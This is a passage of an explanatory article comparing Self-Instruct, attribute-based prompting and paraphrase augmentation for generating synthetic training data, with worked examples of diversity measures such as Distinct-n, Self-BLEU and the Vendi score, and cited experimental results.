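# Generating training data with language models: Self-Instruct, attribute-based prompting and paraphrasing compared on diversity and quality

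## How a language model writes training data, and how the result is measured

Synthetic training data is text that a language model (the generator) writes to train a model (the student). The two can be the same model, but more often the generator is large and expensive to run and the student is small. Three families of methods are most common. Self-Instruct gives the generator a few example tasks and has it write new ones. Attribute-based prompting specifies in each prompt the properties that the sample must have, such as its length, style or location. Paraphrase augmentation has the generator reword existing texts. All three are meant to increase variety, because a generator tends to return similar texts when it is given the same prompt many times.

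People generate training data when they cannot get enough human-written data. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of generation, attributes the shortage to privacy limits, the need for expert writers and the price of annotation. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, adds that the supply of public text is running out and that fields such as medicine and law are short of specialised text. A product can also be too new to have data. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, used six language models to write 118,098 example queries for software that turns typed requests into search filters for the British car marketplace Autotrader. The matching set of human-annotated queries contained 1,214.

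### From prompt to student

The usual pipeline has four steps. First, someone writes a prompt, which may include seed examples (human-written samples for the generator to look at or reword). The generator then picks each next word at random, weighted by its own probabilities, so one prompt can produce many texts. A filter removes malformed texts, near-duplicates and samples whose label or answer looks wrong. Finally, the student trains on what remains. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) report that most methods focus on generating many samples and filtering them heavily, and so discard most of the generated text.

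The evidence on these methods comes from three rather different uses, and a result from one need not carry over to another.

One use of generated data is to train a small classifier. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write news articles on 26 New York Times topics, then used them to train BERT, a much smaller model, to tell the topics apart. The classifier only has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the worst flaw a training sample can have is a wrong label.

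Instruction tuning is the second. A base model, fresh from pretraining, has learned only to continue text. If asked to summarise an email, it may well write another email instead. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, found that the base GPT-3 model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have. Further training on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which does what the prompt asks. Large collections of such pairs now routinely mix human and machine writing, as *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) notes. A bad sample in this data trains the model on a wrong answer or on a task that makes no sense.

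A base model tends to write more varied text than an instruction-tuned model but is worse at following a list of requirements, so attribute-based prompting in practice needs an instruction-tuned generator. Self-Instruct originally used a base model, which works because the prompt is mainly a list of examples to continue.

The third use is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *FineInstructions* (2026) is part of a line of work, going back to at least 2023, that adds generated text to the pretraining data. This data often has no labels, so an error is a false or empty sentence among a very large number of others, and its effect is hard to trace.

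### One seed, three methods

Suppose an airline's help desk sorts questions by subject, with labels such as "flight", "fare" and "baggage". Its one seed example is "Which flights leave Boston on Friday morning?", labeled "flight".

For Self-Instruct, the seed must first be turned into a task with an instruction (name the subject of this question), an input (the question) and an output ("flight"). The generator is given this task along with several others and writes a new one. The new instruction might be "Decide whether this traveller has time to change planes", with the input "Lands in Denver at 14:05, next flight leaves at 14:20 from another terminal" and the output "No". Only the layout of instruction, input and output stays the same. This is useful for instruction tuning, where any sensible task can be used, but it does little for the help desk, because the new examples no longer use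 its labels.

Attribute-based prompting can work without the seed. A class-conditional prompt names only the label, such as "Write a customer's question about flights." An attribute-based prompt adds randomly drawn values, such as a length under twelve words, a worried tone and a departure from Nairobi. The model might then write "Anything from Nairobi to Accra tonight, or am I too late?" Each draw changes the content and style of the question but keeps the same label.

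Paraphrase augmentation is meant to change the wording of a seed but keep its meaning and label. A paraphrase of the seed here could be "What are the Friday morning departures from Boston?" If the generator instead returns "Which flights leave Boston on Friday?", it has dropped "morning", a change in meaning called drift. This is harmless for the help desk's classifier, since the answer is still "flight", but a student that must fill in a search form with day and time would learn to ignore a word that matters. "How much is the Friday morning flight from Boston?" is worse, because the right label is now "fare".

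### Measuring variety

Researchers measure both lexical diversity, which is variety of words and word sequences, and semantic diversity, which is variety of meaning. A good paraphrase adds lexical diversity but hardly any semantic diversity.

The crudest lexical measure is vocabulary size, the number of different words in the dataset. It grows with the amount of text, so it is only useful for comparing datasets of about the same size.

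Distinct-n corrects for that by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced Distinct-n, which divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of words. Other papers divide by the total number of n-grams instead. The seed question and a copy with "Denver" in place of "Boston" together have 14 words and 12 two-word sequences, of which 8 are different. Distinct-2 is then 8/14, or 0.57, under the original definition and 8/12, or 0.67, under the other one.

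Self-BLEU comes from *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for comparing text generators. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences (usually up to four words long) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each sample $s$ in a set $S$ with all the other samples as its references, and averages:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\; S \setminus \{s\})$$

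A high Self-BLEU value means more repetition and less diversity, though some papers, including *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), flip the scale so that higher is better. More seriously, *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports very large differences between the versions in use, and points out that the original code may have included each sample among its own references, which would raise the score. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also warns that none of these scores are meaningfully comparable when the texts differ in length. It seems safest to compare Self-BLEU values only within a single paper.

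For semantic diversity, researchers use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average pairwise similarity of $n$ samples with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is

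$$\text{APS} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

and lower means more diverse. For labelled data it matters a good deal which pairs go into the average. Yu and colleagues report it both within a class and over all pairs, and for the New York Times topics the two versions rank the prompts in opposite orders:

| Training set | Vocabulary | Similarity within a topic | Similarity over all pairs |
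|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 70,800 | 0.358 | 0.122 |
| Class-conditional prompts | 20,600 | 0.568 | 0.135 |
| Attribute-based prompts | 21,400 | 0.474 | 0.182 |

Within a topic, the attribute-based articles are more varied than the articles from plain prompts, but over all pairs of articles they look less varied. This can happen because two articles drawn at random usually belong to different topics (the published averages imply that more than nine pairs in ten do), so the overall figure mostly reflects how far apart the topics are. Attribute-based prompts use the same locations and styles for every topic, which probably brings the topics closer together. This is not obviously bad for a classifier, which can no longer use location as a shortcut to the label.

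Average dissimilarity can also hide duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a molecule generator whose output ranked among the most diverse by this measure, although it contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Most pairs were unlike each other, so the duplicates barely changed the average.

Their alternative, the Vendi score, gives the effective number of distinct samples in a set. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every two of the $n$ samples, with 1 for a sample compared with itself. Dividing the table by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are never negative and add up to 1 (the similarity function has to be positive semidefinite, a condition that cosine similarity meets). They therefore behave like shares of a whole. If one eigenvalue is close to 1, the samples are all variations on one thing.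 If many are equal, the set is spread over many unrelated things. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly shares are spread:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big), \qquad 0 \log 0 = 0$$

Four samples are enough to see how it works.

- All four identical: every entry of $K$ is 1, and the eigenvalues of $K/4$ are 1, 0, 0, 0. The entropy is 0, and the score is $e^0 = 1$.
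- Two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs: the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0, 0. The entropy is $\log 2$, and the score is 2.
- All four unrelated: $K$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each eigenvalue is ¼. The entropy is $\log 4$, and the score is 4.

Real samples fall in between. Four paraphrases of the flight question, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the others, give one eigenvalue of 0.925 and three of 0.025, for a score of about 1.4. In an image-captioning test, Friedman and Dieng found that five captions by different people scored 4.88 on average, while a standard decoding method effectively returned about three distinct captions out of five. Similarity can also be measured without embeddings. Friedman and Dieng compared the captions by shared n-grams, and a later variant called G-Vendi compares samples by the gradients they produce in a small model.

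Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items in which they changed one property at a time. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were, and then checked whether each measure put five such sets in the right order. Average pairwise distance (one minus the average similarity) did fairly well on simulated points, but on Wikipedia sentences its rank correlation with the true order fell to about half, and they advise against using it. For general use they recommend a graph-based measure, graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score. The results depend somewhat on the embedding model. With a different one, average distance gave reasonable results for both the number of topics and the evenness. Much of the literature on generated data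 still relies on average similarity, so small differences in that measure deserve some suspicion.

All of these measures only compare samples with one another. A designer who knows in advance what should vary can also count that variety directly. In *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic tests of AI agents, a person or a model assigns each sample to a combination of attribute values, such as a museum in Austin. The resulting counts are easier to interpret than a Vendi score, but they cover only the kinds of variety that someone thought to list.

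### Measuring quality

"Quality" has no agreed definition in this field, and Wu notes that some papers count diversity as part of it. It is clearer to speak of validity, meaning that a sample is well formed and its label or answer is correct, and to treat the student model's results separately.

The most direct check is a human audit. Wang and colleagues drew 200 of their generated instructions, each with one worked instance, and had a member of their team judge them. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct in only 58%. All three were right in 54%. With 200 samples, the 54% figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, and relying on a single annotator adds some more uncertainty. Although nearly half the data was faulty in some respect, the student trained on it improved by 33 points on unseen tasks.

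Human audits are slow, so a second language model often judges the samples. The measure is then the share of samples whose label the judge accepts, or its average rating. A judge model may miss the same errors that the generator makes, so careful researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. Ventirozos and colleagues compared the majority vote of three judge models with the verdicts of an author who had not seen the votes.

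Another measure tests whether generated samples can pass as real ones. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) puts one generated sample among three real ones and has a strong model pick the one of lowest quality. The indistinguishability rate is the share of trials in which the model fails to pick the generated sample. Random guessing would give 75%, but some generators scored well above that because real data includes odd and untidy entries, which the judge tends to pick. A generator that always writes the most typical email will therefore score very well, which makes the measure a questionable guide for anyone who wants variety.

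The last measure is downstream performance, which is the student's score on a real test set after training on the generated data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this extrinsic evaluation and treats everything measured on the data itself as a proxy for it. This is the result people care about, but each measurement requires a training run and holds for one student and one test. The choice of test can change which method scores best. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that quality matters most when the test resembles the training data, and diversity matters most when the test is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different source.

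### When the measures disagree

No single measure is enough to judge generated data. A thousand copies of one correct flight question would pass any validity audit but have a Vendi score of 1. Random strings of letters can score very high on diversity, so Friedman and Dieng say the Vendi score needs to be paired with a quality measure.

Less realistic data can also train a better model. Zhu and colleagues generated school maths problems with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's problems were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.313 against 0.421. The instruction-tuned model's samples passed as real more often in nearly every domain tested. Yet a small student model scored 22.5% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, after training on the base model's problems, and 17.8% after training on the instruction-tuned model's. The base model's output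 was less varied only in a coding task, where it had copied phrases from the examples in its prompt. This copying also made its samples look more realistic.

Label correctness can also be a poor guide to how useful a dataset is for training. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compared five ways of picking 64 generated samples from the same pool, for two classification tasks in four African languages. The rule that gave the cleanest set, with 90% of labels accepted by the judge, led to an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.163. Keeping the first 64 samples, with 77% accepted, led to 0.167. Within each combination of task and language, the rank correlation between label correctness and F1 averaged 0.04. This evidence is limited, because the study used a single random seed and almost every selection rule led to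 the same poor score in three of the eight combinations. Without those three, the correlation rises to 0.50, though the cleanest set still does not produce the best student model. Label correctness probably helps, but ranking datasets by it alone is risky.

More varied wording does not always make better training data. In the car-search study by Ventirozos and colleagues, the prompts that varied only sentence structure ranked in the top four of nine for lexical diversity, but the student model trained on their output ranked eighth.

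The strongest link between a diversity measure and a student's results comes from *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares a dataset with a reference set and scores fidelity (how close each sample is to some member of the reference set) separately from diversity (how well the samples cover the whole range of the reference set). Wang and colleagues made seven sets of maths problems of nearly equal size by rewriting between 0.1% and 10% of the GSM8K training problems, with more variants of each problem when they started from fewer. The reference set was also machine-written, with one rewrite of every training problem, because a human-written one would have mixed differences in style with differences in the problems themselves. Diversity had a correlation of 0.97 with the student's accuracy, while fidelity showed no significant relation to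 it. But the design kept fidelity nearly constant across the seven sets, so the experiment had little chance of showing its effect. The results are good evidence that diversity helps when quality is already high, but they do not show how much quality one should give up for more diversity.

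## The case for letting a model invent tasks from seed examples: Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues, who introduced Self-Instruct in 2022, point out that when people write training instructions, they mostly write versions of a few popular language-processing tasks. Thinking of a new task takes creativity and solving it takes expertise, so the data is both narrow and expensive. A pretrained model was trained on text about far more activities than a team of annotators would think to list. The case for Self-Instruct is that such a model can propose thousands of usable tasks, provided that the prompt includes a varied sample of tasks and something stops the model from repeating itself.

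Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, argue that expert-written data is too scarce and costly to keep improving models, and that current models often write data as good as human annotators' data. Wang and colleagues' original claim was narrower, since they only needed enough rough but varied tasks to teach a base model to follow instructions.

### The 2022 algorithm

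The loop starts from a pool of 175 tasks, which Wang and colleagues wrote with their labmates. Each has one instruction and one worked instance, meaning an output and, where the task needs one, an input. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short fixed list, and the other 150 are not. GPT-3, a base model, does all the writing from then on. Each round has four steps:

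1. The program picks eight instructions from the pool at random, six human-written and two from earlier rounds. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continues the list from number 9 to number 15 at most.
2. A second prompt asks GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task. The prompt includes 31 seed instructions with the right answers.
3. A third prompt asks GPT-3 for instances of the new task.
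4. Filters remove bad or repetitive samples, and the rest join the pool.

The second step exists only because of a problem with the third. In the natural order, input-first, GPT-3 reads the instruction, makes up an input and then answers it. For classification tasks, this gave most examples the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, the model usually wrote a correct sentence. In output-first generation, GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. For the airline's help desk, it would write "baggage" and then a question about baggage. This produces examples with the rarer labels, though Wang and colleagues still count unbalanced labels among the method's weaknesses.

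Most of the filters are simple rules. They remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which a text model cannot handle, and instructions that are very long or very short. They also remove outputs that just repeat the input, and instances that give different outputs for the same input. The filter meant to protect variety admits a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction in the pool is below 0.7.

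ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It uses their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in that order, with gaps allowed. For texts $X$ and $Y$ with $|X|$ and $|Y|$ words, the usual balanced version is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(X, Y) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(X, Y)}{|X| + |Y|}$$

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Suppose the pool contains the six-word instruction "Name the subject of this question".

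- "Name the language of this question" also has six words and shares five of them in order. Its score is 10/12, or 0.83, and the filter rejects it.
- "Say what the traveller is asking about" has seven words and shares only "the". Its score is 2/13, or 0.15, and it passes.

The filter rejects a new task and accepts a rewording of the old one. The example is extreme, but a filter that only compares words will make both kinds of mistake.

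### What it did for GPT-3

The full run cost about $600 and produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. In the audit of 200 samples, GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks (92% valid) than at solving them (58% correct).

Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on this data, so the generator and the student were the same model. They tested it on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of human-written language tasks. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to compare the model's answers with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Training raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had instruction-tuned on private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

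A good part of that rise probably came from learning the format of an answer. The original GPT-3 rambled, which lowered its ROUGE-L score even when its output contained the answer. T5-LM, another model without instruction tuning and about a sixteenth of the size, scored 25.7. The gains on this test also levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which would be odd if the student were mainly learning new skills.

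To compare Self-Instruct with human-written training data, Wang and colleagues trained two more copies of GPT-3, each on about 50,000 human-made instances. One copy used the data behind an earlier instruction-tuned model called T0 and scored 37.9, slightly below Self-Instruct. The other used the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions itself and scored 49.5. Adding those tasks to the Self-Instruct data raised the score to 51.6, so the generated data still helped.

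The order changed on a second test of 252 new instructions about practical uses such as email, social media and programming. Human raters scored the Self-Instruct student well above the other two, and only 5% behind InstructGPT-001 if answers with minor flaws count as acceptable. This supports the claim that the usual human-written collections miss much of what users want. But the test was favourable to Self-Instruct, because members of the same team wrote the seeds, wrote the test and rated the answers, and because the seeds resembled these instructions more than they resembled Super-NaturalInstructions (the average ROUGE-L between each seed and its closest match was 0.34, against 0.21).

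### Better answers and harder tasks

The outputs were the weakest part of the data, so Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, regenerate them all from the same instructions and inputs. This improved the student's result on the 252 instructions by 10%. More of the original data would not have done this, because the gains from extra data had almost stopped at about 16,000 instructions.

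Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used that stronger model, text-davinci-003, for the whole job. They kept the 175 seeds, simplified the pipeline and generated 52,000 examples for under $500. They then trained Meta's LLaMA 7B, a small base model, on these examples for less than $100 more. In a blind comparison on the Self-Instruct test set, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The five judges were students who had worked on Alpaca, and Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the test was limited. They also found that Alpaca made up facts noticeably often, even compared with text-davinci-003. Still, Alpaca showed that a small academic team could afford the method. It also changed the method's purpose from training a model on its own output to training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one.

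Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), addresses a different weakness, namely that people struggle to write complex instructions. The generator rewrites an existing instruction step by step into harder ones. For example, it might start with "Decide whether this traveller has time to change planes" and add a checked bag, then a closed terminal, then a request for the next best connection. Unlike a paraphrase, each rewrite is supposed to change the task. *WizardLM* reports that human evaluators rated the resulting instructions above human-written ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the student model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's level on 17 of 29 skills.

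A comparison by Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, helps to separate these changes. They trained LLaMA 7B on differently sized portions of several datasets and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the student's answers to those of text-davinci-003. They then fitted the win rate $w$ to the number of examples $N$:

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

A higher $\alpha$ means that the student gains more each time the dataset doubles. Alpaca's data had an $\alpha$ of 1.99, Alpaca-GPT4, which has answers by GPT-4, had 5.40, and the Evol-Instruct data had 5.69. Better answers could therefore have produced most of the improvement over Alpaca without harder tasks. The Evol-Instruct data also came from stronger models than Alpaca's did, so difficulty explains only part of its lead over Alpaca. Human-written data scored lower than both Alpaca-GPT4 and Evol-Instruct.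 The Open Assistant collection had 4.43, and LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, had 2.86.

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the tasks and the answers together. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their generator analyses two seed examples, plans a new task of similar difficulty, and then writes it. For problems with a checkable answer, it also solves the new problem. A filter called Answer-Consistency then has a model solve each of these problems several times, and keeps the problem only if the most common answer matches the generator's.

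The main experiment used 893 hard reasoning questions from the s1k collection as seeds. The generator was Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and the student was its base version. The student learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tried each problem repeatedly and got a reward for right answers. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one science test.

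| Training data | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% |
| The seed questions themselves | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, with answers reasoned step by step | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered, larger run | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Training on plain Self-Instruct data gave slightly worse results than training on the seed data, even though it included more than five times as many questions. The seed answers came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but training on the seed questions still scored 43.8% when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers. For hard problems, then, the 2022 method no longer helped. Reasoning through the answers added 6.8 points and reasoning while writing the questions added another 3.5, so better answers again seem to account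 for most of the gain.

The results were closer for ordinary requests without a single right answer. Students trained on CoT-Self-Instruct data had an average win rate of 53.9% on two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.4% for Self-Instruct and 46.8% for real user requests from the WildChat collection. After filtering with a reward model (a model that scores answers), these rose to 54.7%, 49.1% and 50.7%, so human requests beat Self-Instruct but not the version with planning.

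Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues also changed how examples are chosen for the prompt. The original loop mixes seeds at random to encourage variety, but they found that this could produce unnatural tasks, for example when one seed is about storytelling and the other about coding. They therefore sorted the seeds for ordinary requests into eight categories and drew both examples from the same category.

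### Does the pool outgrow its seeds?

None of these changes addresses the main objection to Self-Instruct, that the generated tasks stay close to the seeds. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe this as a common result of prompting with examples, and add that variety tends to fall as such a dataset grows.

The loop's design gives some reason to expect this, because six of the eight examples in every prompt are human-written. Each of the 175 seeds therefore appears in about one prompt in 29 throughout the run, while each generated task appears in about one in 25,000 once the pool holds 50,000 of them. The seeds keep most of the influence however large the pool gets. Wang and colleagues note that coding examples make coding tasks more likely, and that more diverse seeds give more diverse tasks. They also expect the method to help most with tasks that are common in the pretraining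 text and least with unusual ones.

Their defence is that many of the new instructions had little ROUGE-L overlap with even the most similar seed. *REFINE-AF* (2025) found the same with three much smaller open models, LLaMA 2 7B, LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B. But this evidence has the same weakness as the filter, because "Say what the traveller is asking about" would count as a new task here too.

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) ran a much longer loop. It started from 639 tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line and ran fifteen rounds, using the tasks accepted in each round as seeds for the next. The effective number of domains, which is the exponential of the entropy as in the Vendi score, barely changed, from 11.22 to 11.09, so the pool did not shrink to a few subjects. The procedure limited concentration when it selected seeds for each round, which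 probably helped. However, the count puts each task in the domain of the seed from which it descends, so it could not have detected new domains and cannot show whether the tasks ever moved beyond the range of the seeds.

The other half of the objection, that a word-overlap filter misses repeated ideas, has a more direct answer, since designers can replace the filter or add to it. *SeRL* (2025) keeps the original threshold of 0.7 but adds a difficulty filter that drops a problem if the model's repeated answers agree too often or too rarely. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that the 0.7 threshold discards about half of all generated instructions, so it raises the threshold to 0.85 and sorts the instructions into clusters to keep each training batch varied.

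*CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate a computer, uses three checks for repetition. The first flags a new task if its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more with that of an earlier task, which should catch many paraphrases that ROUGE-L would miss. The second rejects a task that shares more than half of its four-word sequences with an earlier one. The third allows a sentence pattern such as "Apply X formatting to column Y" at most three times per application. A task that fails any check goes back to the generator for a rewrite.

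Better filters can remove repetition, but they cannot add a subject that the generator never produces. *CUA-Gym* therefore also works from a list of features that the tasks should cover. A first pass produces at least 25 tasks for each feature, and a second pass adds tasks for combinations that still have few. Much of the variety then comes from the designers' list.

### Finding variety outside the seeds

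Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to widen the range of tasks by keeping the seeds and adding topics. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, they used the usual 175 seeds and described 20 types of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as questions that need legal expertise or real-time information. They had the base model LLaMA-65B propose topics for each type, such as water, removed the duplicates, and then had the model write instructions for each combination of type and topic. This is close to attribute-based prompting, and persona prompting does something similar with descriptions of people.

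The full method, which also included 16 written principles for good answers and five worked examples, required people to write fewer than 300 lines. Sun and colleagues report that the resulting model, Dromedary, beat both Alpaca and text-davinci-003 on several benchmarks. Because the principles shaped every answer, that comparison does not show how much the topics contributed.

Instruction backtranslation gets its variety from real documents. Li and colleagues assumed that much of the web consists of good answers to questions that nobody has written down. They trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples in reverse, to produce an instruction from an output, and applied it to 502,000 passages of web text. A passage on packing a suitcase might get the instruction "How do I fit a week's clothes into cabin baggage?" The output is human-written, and its subject does not depend on the seed examples.

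Most of the pairs were not good enough to use without selection, and training the student on more unselected pairs did not improve it. Li and colleagues therefore had a model trained on the seeds rate every pair on a five-point scale, retrained it on the best pairs and had it rate every pair again. The strictest cut-off left 41,821 pairs. The student kept improving as it was trained on more of these, with the highest $\alpha$ in their comparison, 6.95. The selected data also added less common kinds of task that the seeds lacked.

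The 65-billion-parameter student, called Humpback, won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, while LIMA at the same size won 62.7%. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 190,000 Evol-Instruct examples from ChatGPT and GPT-4 did slightly better than Humpback, at 86.3%. Documents can evidently largely replace a stronger generator, but using a stronger generator was still the easier way to get a high score.

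*Self-Foveate* (2025) also draws its instructions from raw text. Its instructions were at least as diverse as crowdsourced questions on both Self-BLEU and embedding distance, which is better evidence of variety than an overlap score alone.

Magpie uses no seed examples. Input to an instruction-tuned model follows a fixed template, with a marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's request, then a marker that opens the reply. Xu and colleagues supplied only the first marker. Because the model continues whatever text it is given, it generated a plausible request. They then sent that request back to the model to get an answer. They collected three million examples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 12 cents per thousand, and one million from the 70B version at $1.10 per thousand.

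To compare datasets, they trained the same base model, Llama-3-8B, on each. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 user requests in AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training data | Conversations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% |
| WildChat (real user requests) | 652,000 | 14.6% |
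| Magpie, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 22.0% |
| Magpie, written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the two datasets generated with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Magpie scores about three times as high as the other. Magpie is also three times as large, but size is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since GenQA, a synthetic dataset of 6.5 million conversations, scored only 9.1%. The older datasets are also at a disadvantage because their answers came from older models.

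Data generated without seeds is still skewed. More than half of the requests in Magpie's 70B set are for information, and few need careful reasoning. The student trained on the filtered 70B set scored 47.9% on the maths test GSM8K, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.7%. Xu and colleagues had to add 150,000 maths, coding and reasoning examples to raise their student's score to 63.1%. They suspect that the model generating the requests partly reproduces the kinds of request in its own instruction-tuning data. If so, Magpie still depends on seeds of a sort, but the model's developer chose them and the user cannot see them.

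Magpie also gives little control over the subject, although a system prompt can steer the model towards a field or a language. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) studied the case where someone wants a particular dataset but has no examples of it. They gave five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, short descriptions of eight datasets, such as medical questions or Serbian car advertisements, and asked for up to 20,000 samples of each. They compared the results with the output of a system from their own company, Adaption.

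Asking for one sample at a time produced almost no diversity. No model tested this way scored above 0.03 on an embedding-based diversity measure. The best approach was to ask for as many samples as would fit in one response, presumably because the model then has its earlier samples in its context. If so, this supports the first condition in the case for Self-Instruct, that the model needs varied examples in its context.

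Even with the best approach, between 6% and 19% of the frontier models' prompts were exact duplicates of others in the set. As the set grew from 2,000 to 20,000 samples, diversity fell by 15% for Claude Opus 5 and by 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while it held steady for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much stronger generators therefore still need the second condition, some protection against repetition. Adaption's system produced no exact duplicates, and its diversity rose by 7% over the same range. However, its samples were less relevant to the request than Claude Opus 5's (7.5 against 8.9 out of 10), so some of the extra variety may have come from off-topic samples.

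Singh and colleagues also trained three models on 20,000 medical examples from each generator and had a judge model rank their answers to real medical questions. The Llama-3.3-70B student trained on Adaption's data came first on 54% of the questions, the same model without extra training on 25%, and the best student trained on a frontier model's data on 9%. For Gemma-4-31B, the student trained on Adaption's data came first on 41%, and the untrained model on 21%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the untrained model did better, with 44% against 38% for the student trained on Adaption's data. First-place shares exaggerate differences when candidates with similar answers split the wins, which may have lowered the shares of the students trained on frontier models' data. None of the generators used seeds, so it is unclear whether a few dozen good examples and a duplicate filter would have closed the gap.

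## The case for stating the variation in the prompt: attributes and personas

Self-Instruct relies on the generator to come up with new material once it has seen enough examples. Attribute-based prompting instead assumes that a generator asked only for examples of a class will keep returning a few typical versions, however many samples it produces, so the prompt has to specify how the samples should vary.

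Some notation makes the argument more precise. Let $c$ be the class, such as "flight", let $x$ be a generated text, and let $a$ stand for everything the class leaves open, such as length, tone and place. A class-conditional prompt draws texts from

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, a)$$

The weights $p(a \mid c)$ are the generator's habits. If 90% of the flight questions it writes concern delays at American airports, then about 90% of the dataset will too, and a larger dataset only contains more of them. Attribute-based prompting replaces these weights with a distribution $q(a)$ that the designer chooses, usually an even spread over a list of values:

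$$p_{\text{attr}}(x \mid c) = \sum_a q(a)\, p(x \mid c, a)$$

The second formula also shows where the method can fail. The method varies only the listed attributes, so within any one combination of values the text still follows the generator's own distribution, $p(x \mid c, a)$. If the program draws each value independently, it can also produce combinations that make no sense.

### How AttrPrompt builds its prompts

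Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called AttrPrompt, which produced the New York Times articles in the first section's diversity table. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) proposes the attributes and writes the texts, and a person chooses among the proposals. There are four steps:

1. The designer asks ChatGPT which attribute dimensions matter for the task. For news articles, one reply listed subtopic, length, location, reader group, style and time. The researchers kept subtopic, length, location and style.
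2. ChatGPT suggests values for the dimensions, and a person keeps the good ones. Class-independent values, such as the six continents, suit every topic. Class-dependent values suit only one, so ChatGPT lists ten subtopics for each news topic separately.
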